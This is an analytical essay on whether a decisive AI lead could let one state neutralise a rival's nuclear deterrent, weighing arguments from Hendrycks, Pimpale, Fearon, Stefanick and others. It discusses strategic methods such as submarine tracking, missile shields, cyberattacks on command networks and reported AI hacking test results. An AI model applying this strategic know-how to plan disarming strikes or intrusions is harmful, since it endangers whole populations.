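# The claim that superintelligence could neutralise rivals' nuclear deterrents

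## What the paper says about nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) suggests that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to find, disable or block a rival's nuclear weapons. If this is right, the rival could no longer answer a nuclear attack in kind, and the state with the AI could coerce or attack it without fearing for its own cities. The idea is a conjecture, since nobody has yet built superintelligence, and it is one step in a longer argument about how great powers should handle advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

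### Why survival matters more than numbers

A state with second-strike capability can deter attacks because it can absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani called this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. When two states both have it and neither can remove the other's, attacking first is suicidal. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

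The number of warheads is a poor guide to whether a state has a secure second strike. If a state keeps 1,000 warheads at five air bases whose locations the enemy knows, a handful of missiles could destroy them all. A state with 100 warheads on submarines that nobody can find is in a far stronger position. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military surveillance, credits hardening and concealment with having kept arsenals safe for most of the nuclear age. Hardening means putting enough concrete and steel around a missile that it survives a near miss.

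The largest nuclear powers spread their weapons across a triad of land-based forces, submarines and bombers, and each leg relies on a different mix of the two.

- Missiles in silos sit at known locations, so they depend on hardening. An attacker has to land a warhead very close to each silo, which means that several hundred silos soak up several hundred warheads. Silo missiles can also leave within minutes, and this allows launch on warning: firing back when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which give up the concrete in exchange for being hard to find.
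- Bombers are slow, and on the runway they are easy targets. But they can take off at the first alarm, and leaders can call them back, which nobody can do with a missile.
- Submarines depend on concealment almost entirely. Seawater blocks most forms of surveillance, and for that reason strategists have long regarded submarines as the most survivable leg. *Fluid Foundations*, a study of submarines and nuclear stability, treats the transparency of the ocean as something that varies and that technology can change.

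An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to deal with all of these forces at nearly the same time, and there are three ways to do so. The first is to destroy the weapons before they launch, in a disarming first strike, which strategists also call a "splendid" first strike. The second is to disable nuclear command and control (the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch) so that intact weapons never receive an order. The third is to intercept the missiles after they launch.

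If a state has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, two launchers will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 13 per cent. Few leaders would risk their own cities on those odds. The three methods are more dangerous in combination, because a missile shield that would be hopeless against 200 missiles might cope with two. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which would be wrong if a single fault in the command network could stop them all from firing.

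### Section 3.1.2 of the expert version

The paper exists in a standard version of ten pages and an expert version of 32. The passage on nuclear weapons is in section 3.1.2 of the expert version, which Hendrycks and colleagues posted on 7 March 2025 and revised on 14 April. The executive summary omits the details of the argument, including submarines, mobile launchers and interceptors. It does use the phrase "strategic monopoly" and mention MAD, but it presents MAD as the model for the paper's own idea of a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

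Section 3.1.2 describes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can expect to win any fight that stays below the nuclear threshold, but its rival's working nuclear arsenal still limits what it can demand. A "strategic monopoly" removes that limit by overturning the nuclear balance, which leaves rivals at one state's mercy.

Some of the weapons in this debate bear mainly on the lower tier, subnuclear dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the paper, lists next-generation drones and comprehensively destructive cyberweapons among the "superweapons" that superhuman AI scientists might develop. Either could decide a conventional war, but neither would obviously stop a submarine on patrol from launching its nuclear missiles. Evidence for subnuclear dominance is therefore not enough to establish strategic monopoly,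 which would also require neutralising rivals' nuclear deterrents.

The paper lists several possibilities for the higher tier. The best known is a "transparent ocean", in which an advance in sensing or analysis reveals where submarines are. This worry is older than the paper and does not depend on superintelligence. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, though Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds no meaningful near-term threat to the submarine forces that are survivable today. Another possibility is pinpointing mobile launchers on land. Both belong to the method of destroying weapons before they launch.

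AI-generated deception fits best under attacks on command and control. Leaders who cannot tell a real warning from a forged one, or crews who cannot tell a real order from a fake, may fail to retaliate even if all their missiles work. They may also retaliate against an attack that never happened, which is a serious drawback for anyone planning to use this method. A missile shield is a form of interception, so the short list touches on all three ways to defeat a second strike.

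The paper also allows for "unknown unknowns", meaning inventions nobody has thought of yet. An engineer can study sonar or count interceptors to judge whether a particular scheme would work, but no such study can rule out a weapon that has no description. This possibility therefore cannot be refuted, and it adds no evidence of its own. It is only as persuasive as the general belief that a much greater intelligence would find some way to neutralise nuclear deterrents.

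The paper covers all of this in one paragraph, in terms of what "might" or "could" happen. It does not explain how a sensor would distinguish a quiet submarine from the noise of the sea, how many interceptors a shield would need, when any of this might exist or how likely it is. This treatment is reasonable if the aim is to show that a danger deserves attention, but it is not an engineering case, and people who cite it as one misrepresent the paper. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made a stronger claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that such an advantage "seems likely" to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

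Hendrycks (2025) wrote in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary posted to the forum LessWrong, that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining MAD, which he called "a high bar". He added that a state with superintelligence might get around MAD in several ways.

### The argument from faster invention

Because the list of weapons is so thin, the paper's argument depends on a claim about the pace of discovery. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a superintelligence would speed up all military invention, so its owner would not need any particular weapon on the list to work out. They write that the ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than everyone else is more important than any specific superweapon. They compare a state with this ability to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, where the weaker side could neither match nor properly understand what it was up against.

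The leading countries are now close together, but the paper argues that one state could get far ahead through an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without human researchers. Hendrycks gave a rough example in an interview with Kevin Frazier for the Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). A company with about 200 researchers might run 100,000 copies of an AI that is as good as the best of them, each working at 100 times human speed. Taken at face value, that is 50,000 times the research labour, but research also depends on experiments and computing power, which would not grow to match. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed by the same authors published in TIME the week the paper was released, also stressed the "expanding lead" that automated AI research could give to the first nation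 to have it.

The comparison with the Conquistadors illustrates subnuclear dominance well, but it supports the claim of a strategic monopoly less than it seems to. The Aztecs lost a conventional war to an enemy with better weapons and many local allies, while also suffering from smallpox, and they had no means of destroying Spain. A nuclear arsenal exists so that a state that is losing, or is hopelessly behind in technology, can still inflict unbearable damage on the winner. The comparison extends to a strategic monopoly only if one assumes that faster invention would also neutralise that arsenal before its owner uses it or improves its protection.

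Hendrycks and Khoja also use the word "field". Fielding a weapon means possessing it in useful numbers, which requires factories as well as a design.

### Hendrycks on missile defence

Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, told Frazier that weapons research by a superintelligence might produce a good anti-ballistic missile system. He said this would reduce an adversary's second-strike capability and that it "totally gets rid of mutual assured destruction". But reducing a second strike doesn't necessarily end MAD. If a shield stops half of the surviving missiles and the other half can destroy a dozen cities, MAD is still in place. Only a nearly perfect shield, or a decent one behind a very successful first strike, gets rid of it.

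He then described these ideas as "possibilities". He argued that anyone who thinks superintelligence would not be destabilising has to bet that humanity has already explored technology nearly to its limits, so that extra intelligence would lead to no important breakthroughs. He did not expect people to accept that bet.

This is probably the best statement of the paper's position, and it is a claim about confidence. Nobody can be sure that a superintelligence would fail to break nuclear deterrence, and a government whose survival is at stake will not treat "probably not" as good enough. The argument cannot show that a scheme for disarming a rival would succeed, and one can accept it while still thinking that any given scheme would fail. It also presents too stark a choice, since technology could still bring many surprises while submarines remain easier to hide than to find.

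Other parts of the expert version suggest that a missile shield would be hard to build. It counts the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme President Reagan announced in 1983 to protect the United States from Soviet missiles, as a failure. Its chapter on competitiveness treats industrial capacity as a limit on missile defence, so by its account brilliant designs would not be enough. It also cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences. The treaty is a useful precedent for the argument about confidence, because the two governments agreed to it when neither had a shield that could stop a large attack.

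### Two misreadings

The paper's claim that AI could disarm a nuclear state applies to superintelligence, not to existing AI. Hendrycks described superintelligence to Frazier as far better than the world's experts at virtually everything, including weapons research. The claim also depends on control. According to the Center for AI Safety's own summary, *Superintelligence Strategy* in the AI Safety Newsletter, a state that builds such a system will either keep control of it or lose it, and only a state that keeps control could hold a strategic monopoly. In the interview, Hendrycks gave AI that makes the oceans more transparent, or that locates mobile launchers, as an example of a specific capability that could be destabilising, and he brought in superintelligence afterwards, with missile defence. So he seems to think that part of the threat to second strikes could come from narrower systems,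 though he still spoke of these as future systems.

In section 3.4, Hendrycks and colleagues reject the pursuit of a strategic monopoly in favour of a strategy they call multipolar, so it is also a mistake to read the paper as advice to seek a monopoly. The section also considers a hands-off approach and a moratorium. Hendrycks told Frazier that the American form of the monopoly strategy, a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, would be "extremely escalatory". In his LessWrong commentary he predicted that rival states would sabotage such a project, because its datacentres would be easy to detect and target and because those states would understand the consequences of an American success for them. In his account, the possible loss of their nuclear deterrent is a large part of those consequences.

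## The case that a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

Nuclear states have usually had time to respond to new weapons. Long-range missiles, multiple warheads and better guidance arrived over decades, and each side used that time to protect its arsenal. The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates why this mattered with a hypothetical in which the United States acquired a mature intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had not yet fielded a nuclear submarine. American leaders would have had a strong reason to strike before the Soviets could diversify their arsenal. People who think AI could disarm a nuclear state mostly expect it to create a similar technological lead.

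### The premise about speed

Hendrycks and colleagues write that even if an intelligence recursion sped up AI research only tenfold, it could fit a decade of AI development into a year. This would turn a small lead into a big one. Govind Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the American lead over China at seven months. If the leader started a tenfold recursion with that lead, it would make 70 months of progress at the old rate, or nearly six years' worth, by the time the follower reached the same starting point.

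A decade of AI development does not amount to a decade of weapons development, though, because somebody still has to build and test prototypes. Pimpale concedes this and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the gain for the whole job. If design and analysis take 80 per cent of a weapons programme's time and AI makes them instantaneous, the programme finishes in a fifth of the time, and extra intelligence cannot improve on that. A tenfold gain is possible only if building and testing take no more than a tenth of the time today. He estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival.

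There is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

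This shows that OpenAI has recently become much better at pretraining, but not that research is going seven times faster, because nobody knows how to convert loss into research time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning in those stages. According to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of AI ability show no matching break in trend.

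The steep line could also have a fairly mundane cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Catching up like this would make the line steep for a while even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

A more direct measurement comes from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the 1.9-fold acceleration and says METR thought AI had probably driven much of it but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The best available figure is therefore a rough doubling at one company, compared with the tenfold speedup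 in the paper's illustration. Neither this figure nor the OpenAI data measures the gap between countries, on which a disarming strike would depend.

### Pimpale's six requirements

The most concrete version of the case comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He does not assume superintelligence. His scenario takes place in the mid-2030s, when AI can do most programming and routine office work, and one of the two leading countries is well ahead of the other. An attacker would have to meet six requirements at once:

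1. Suppress launch on warning, either with weapons that arrive very quickly or by disrupting the warning.
2. Track the rival's submarines in real time and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find the mobile launchers, which are easy to destroy once the attacker knows where they are.
4. Destroy every silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

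Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept all of these requirements from being met. Cold War history partly supports him. By his account, the United States tracked almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. If that is right, a disarming strike was plausible even with the technology of 40 years ago. But his argument fits the sixth requirement poorly, because cheaper satellites would not make a president more willing to start a nuclear war.

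Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime, when most bombers are at their airfields, the mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea. The attacker has to find those few submarines and hit everything else before the rival can launch it. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, but he estimates that the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

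But the attacker must first build huge networks of satellites and interceptors without alarming anyone. Pimpale suggests it could disguise some of them as civilian projects, though he admits a single intelligence leak could ruin the plan. The attacker could instead build them openly and hope the rival gives in without a fight, but then the rival would have years to prepare.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

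A moving submarine disturbs the water above it, and in some conditions a radar satellite can detect the wake on the surface. Pimpale envisions satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into one detailed image and works at night and through cloud. With enough of them, a state could watch the oceans almost continuously. He would add satellites carrying lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. He writes that lidar can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather.

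Both methods can spot a submarine but not track it continuously, so Pimpale would send underwater drones to follow it. Existing drones don't operate well enough on their own, and AI would probably help most directly by making them more autonomous. The same radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers on land, with AI sorting through the images.

The proposal's parts work better together than separately, because a satellite only has to detect a submarine often enough for a drone to reach it. Tracking would still be difficult, since wakes show up only in some conditions and the captain chooses the submarine's speed and depth. If one submarine evades its drone on the day of the attack, the attacker may lose dozens of cities. Pimpale is describing the 2030s, so the proposal is consistent with Sanchez's finding that today's survivable submarines face no meaningful near-term threat.

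### Accuracy and low-yield weapons

Pimpale's argument about the taboo relies on a 2017 finding by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that modern missiles are far more precise than those of the Cold War. Pimpale expects further improvements to bring the average miss down to a few metres. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power, so an attacker who halves the average miss can destroy the same silo with a warhead an eighth as powerful.

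Cold War planners made up for poor aim with warheads of hundreds of kilotons, and the fallout would have killed millions. Pimpale thinks very small, very accurate warheads could reduce the death toll to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start.

In 2006, Lieber and Press had also modelled an American surprise attack on Russia. According to Pimpale, they counted 799 targets with Russia at a low level of alert, and assigned 2,890 warheads to destroy them. He acknowledges that they made several optimistic assumptions, and Russia's forces were then in much worse shape than they are now. Better accuracy should reduce the number of warheads needed, but the attack would still involve hundreds of nuclear explosions.

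This requirement is in tension with the others. A small warhead must land closer to a silo to destroy it, so a guidance fault that would not matter with a large warhead leaves the silo intact. An attacker who wants to be certain will prefer larger warheads, which produce more fallout. It is also doubtful that the taboo on nuclear weapons is mainly about the number of deaths, since leaders may fear what happens after anyone uses one, whatever its size.

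### Does the cost argument work?

Pimpale's central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10 to 1 against the defender. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the ratio would become 10 to 1 in the defender's favour.

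That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. This would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile.

His evidence supports an even smaller saving. He uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the aerospace industry's spending goes on intellectual work. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 per cent of the costs would remain.

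| Fall in the interceptor's cost | Price of an interceptor | Spending on the shield per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 |
| Research and administration become free | $3.1–5.1 million | $3.10–5.10 |
| Tenfold, as in Pimpale's forecast | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold, as in his example | $100,000 | $0.10 |

The remaining cost is production, which includes materials, components, technicians who weld and assemble, and some engineers who oversee them. These costs would have to fall by a further factor of three to five even to reach parity, and by a factor of 31 to 51 to reach the $100,000 interceptor.

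Pimpale replies that components also contain a lot of intellectual work. His example is star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. One can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and most of the difference is testing and development spread over a small number of units. Defence products also carry extra costs for paperwork and security-cleared staff. So a tenfold saving on some components seems plausible.

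But a state that orders 100,000 interceptors would spread the development costs very thinly even without AI. At that scale the price depends mostly on manufacturing, so automating design work would save little per unit unless it produced a design that was much cheaper to make. Pimpale says his forecast does not require progress in robotics. The tenfold version might not, but it is hard to see how the hundredfold version could happen without it.

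A better defence of the argument is that a rich state can afford a bad cost ratio. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each and $100 billion at $1 million each. The United States could pay $100 billion over several years, so a tenfold fall in the price of an interceptor would matter a great deal even though it only brings the ratio to parity.

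A space-based defence needs many interceptors for each missile, because most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a figure of over 1,600 interceptors to stop one Hwasong-18, a North Korean missile, with confidence. A modern missile that climbs faster would require many times as many. At 1,600 per missile, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a successful first strike, but not an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal.

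All these calculations also assume that the rival gets no benefit from AI. If its missiles became ten times cheaper as well, the ratio would return to ten to one.

### Hacking and nuclear command

Pimpale sees the most direct use for AI in cyberattack, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence. Launch on warning requires a series of steps by sensors, leaders and crews, and a delay at any step could leave missiles in their silos when the attacker's warheads arrive. But he also calls cyberattack the hardest method to guarantee, and warns that a rival that notices an intruder may raise its alert level. In his shorter article, he thinks outright hacking of the warning systems is unlikely and expects confusion or delay instead.

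AI has become much better at breaking into networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

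Zero Energy is a much harder simulated company network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

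The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, but this matters little here because a government attacking its rival would do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two conditions that matter more: no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Governments generally keep nuclear command and control apart from the internet, so an attacker may need a spy or a tampered component just to get in. The system also includes people who check orders and several separate channels for sending them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions hardened satellites and airborne command posts, which could still pass on an order to retaliate if the internet went down.

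The attacker also has to succeed at a particular minute, on equipment that it probably cannot rehearse against. It must block all five of its rival's channels, because blocking four would not be enough. A model in the test, by contrast, passes even if it takes 15 hours to get into a company network. The Zero Energy result is therefore only weak evidence that anyone could disable a nuclear arsenal, though it is good evidence that AI hacking is improving quickly.

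### Which states are most exposed

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expresses doubt that either a first strike or a missile shield would be enough alone, but takes the combination more seriously. It also describes a slower method, in which the leading state never gives its rival a clear reason to launch. The leading state would build up overwhelming conventional and economic strength, demand one concession at a time and use AI to persuade the rival's elite that resistance is pointless. The danger is that nobody knows which demand would lead a frightened leader to use nuclear weapons.

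The author then asks which states the United States could overcome with a large lead in AI:

- **China:** probably not. It has only about 600 warheads and a less developed triad than Russia, but it has its own AI industry. It could use AI to improve its protection, and as long as the Americans remained unsure of success it would gain more time to do so.
- **Russia:** more likely, in the long run. It has a huge and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and armed forces would eventually become obsolete unless a country such as China helped.
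- **Smaller nuclear states:** much easier. They have fewer warheads, fewer ways to deliver them and, for the most part, more dependence on other countries.

The ranking gives AI more weight than warheads, so it rates China as harder to overcome than Russia. This follows from the premise about speed, but it is awkward for the wider argument, because Hendrycks and colleagues mostly discuss the rivalry between the United States and China.

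The Russian case is also not really about disarmament. The author compares it to the fall of the Soviet Union, which economic pressure helped cause. But Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and still deters attacks with it, so a country can become poor and backward and still be too dangerous to invade.

The number of warheads is again a poor guide to how hard the smaller states would be to disarm. Britain has no silos or mobile launchers, but it always keeps a missile submarine on patrol, which an attacker would have to find. Pimpale notes that because Britain and France belong to NATO, China might have to deal with their arsenals too if it struck the United States.

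## The case that a well-protected arsenal would survive

Most sceptics accept that AI will make nuclear weapons easier to find, but they argue that a disarming first strike has to be nearly perfect and that the defender can thwart it with measures that are cheaper and simpler than the attack. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Fearon uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for anything from current systems to superintelligence, so his argument covers the case Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

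### A strike nobody can rehearse

Fearon thinks hitting every part of an arsenal at once would take thousands of uncertain steps, each dependent on sensors, missiles, software or people working as intended. If 1,000 steps must all succeed and each is 99.9 per cent reliable, the strike works only 37 per cent of the time. If each step is 99.99 per cent reliable, it works 90 per cent of the time.

A sensible attacker would build in backups, so the real odds could be better than this. But Fearon's main worry is how anyone would know them. An air traffic system is also very complicated, but it runs every day and engineers learn from its failures. A disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail, and Fearon doesn't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

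The attacker could test some parts of its plan. It could fire missiles on its own test ranges, and it could follow a rival's submarines for years and count how often it lost track of them. But it couldn't test all the parts together, or find out how the rival's crews would behave once they thought a war had started.

The defender can also make an attack's odds of success harder to estimate. A general can choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, and even a superintelligence could not predict the result without information about the coin. This only prevents prediction, so a satellite may still see a launcher once it moves. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command networks from outside networks, and find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

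### Calvinball and mind control

Fearon complains that arguments about AGI tend to turn into Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. Someone suggests that AGI could hack the command network, someone else suggests isolating the network, and the first person then says that AGI could brainwash the people who run it. Fearon argues that if one may assume any capability the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on AI everywhere, immediately. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

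This is a fair objection to anyone who uses an unspecified invention to justify a specific policy. It is weaker against Hendrycks, who claims only that nobody can rule such an invention out.

Fearon allows one exception, in which one side develops highly effective, targeted mind control before the other. He has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's top five problems. The exception may be wider than he suggests. Spies already use blackmail and bribery, and an AI that excelled at both could compromise some of the people in a command network without mind control. But the attacker would need to compromise enough of them to stop every submarine from firing.

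### Submarines

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examine the arsenal one part at a time in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. He also described a cheap countermeasure, playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

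Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, breaks the hunt for submarines into search, detection, identification and tracking, and asks what could go wrong at each stage. One problem is false alarms. A sensor listening across a noisy ocean has to test for submarines thousands or millions of times an hour. If it runs a million tests an hour and one in 10,000 gives a false alarm, it produces 100 false alarms an hour, when there may be only ten real submarines to find. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the sensor less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines.

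The submarines also keep moving, so one may enter water that the searcher has already covered. In the standard model of random search, sweeping an area as large as the whole search zone gives a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. It takes three times as much searching to reach 95 per cent, and 4.6 times as much to reach 99 per cent. The attacker also has to keep track of every submarine it has found while it searches for the rest.

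Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay in "bastions", waters near home that aircraft, mines and attack submarines can defend. The United States has also lost much of its capacity to hunt them there. It had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but its whole navy had only 50 in 2022.

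Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improved detection, and Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary.

These are good reasons to doubt that submarines are about to become visible. But one of Stefanick's two main arguments assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors in parallel, and people who worry about a large AI lead are worried about a world in which they don't.

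Submarines have been vulnerable before. Winter-Levy cited a study by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviets were slow to adapt.

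Winter-Levy thinks the Americans never came close to being able to carry out a disarming strike, while Pimpale thinks they tracked almost all the Soviet missile submarines. Both could be right, because tracking almost all of them isn't enough for a disarming strike. The Soviets eventually adapted by retreating to bastions and building quieter submarines. But the Americans were able to track most of the submarines for years before that, and a rival with AI might need to track all of them for only one day.

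### Mobile launchers

Land is easier to watch than the sea, and Winter-Levy accepts that AI is well suited to searching huge numbers of images for truck-mounted launchers. The attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact location, because it can bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. If AI shrinks that area, the attacker needs fewer warheads to destroy each launcher.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald studied whether radar satellites could track mobile launchers. He designed satellite constellations, simulated how often they would detect a moving launcher, and then modelled nuclear attacks that allowed for the remaining uncertainty about its position. He found that tracking would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He judged that such a system was unlikely to threaten the launchers' survival in practice, because countermeasures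 were cheap or already available.

The countermeasures support this finding better than the price does, because Pimpale's whole argument is that AI will make satellites cheaper. Lalwani suggested covering roads with netting, building decoy trucks and moving at night or under cloud, and said that in a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites. Cheaper satellites would help against some of these measures, but not much against a good decoy.

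Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that American radar satellites could continuously track the launchers of China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple precautions. But he found that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them, and a big enough arsenal can partly make up for poor information.

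### Does computer science rule it out?

RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, Geist argues that no AI will be able to solve the sensor fusion problem that a disarming strike poses (combining data from many sensors into one picture of where everything is), because the problem is computationally intractable.

Tracking identical vehicles is hard partly because each one has to be matched from one image to the next. If a satellite takes two pictures of ten identical trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the trucks in the first with those in the second. A third picture raises the number to about 13 trillion. A computer can quickly find the best match between two pictures. With three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer, and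 few researchers expect quantum computers to provide one.

But NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it doesn't settle whether an attacker could solve the problem in practice. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, and software finds very good routes every day. An attacker needs a good answer to one particular problem, and can rule out most of the 13 trillion combinations because a truck can't travel 100 kilometres in five minutes. Winter-Levy also mentioned Geist's argument, but said he didn't know whether he would go that far.

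A lack of information is a more serious obstacle than a lack of computing power. If a decoy and a submarine produce the same signal, no computer can tell them apart from that signal. The attacker has to get closer, use a different kind of sensor or attack both. If the defender has ten submarines and 90 convincing decoys, the attacker has 100 targets. Geist has also worked with Alvin Moon on a preliminary account of what superintelligent computers can't do, considering the laws of physics as well as computational complexity.

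AI could improve the decoys too. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could adjust their signatures to mimic a missile submarine, and that AI could splice fake images into a satellite feed. It predicts that any lead in the contest between hiding and finding will be brief and hard to measure.

### Command networks and automatic retaliation

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike. American nuclear command and control has more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit. AI doesn't help much with destroying bunkers that deep, but it might help an attacker get into the command networks and delay an order.

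An attacker could probably expect no more than a delay. Fearon notes that disabling a network is temporary, so the attacker still has to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy added that the attacker would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, and that the victim might treat an intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could rehearse only on a model of the network, and the model's accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a very secret system.

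It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation. The recent British tests of AI hacking do not show whether this is right, because nobody was defending the network.

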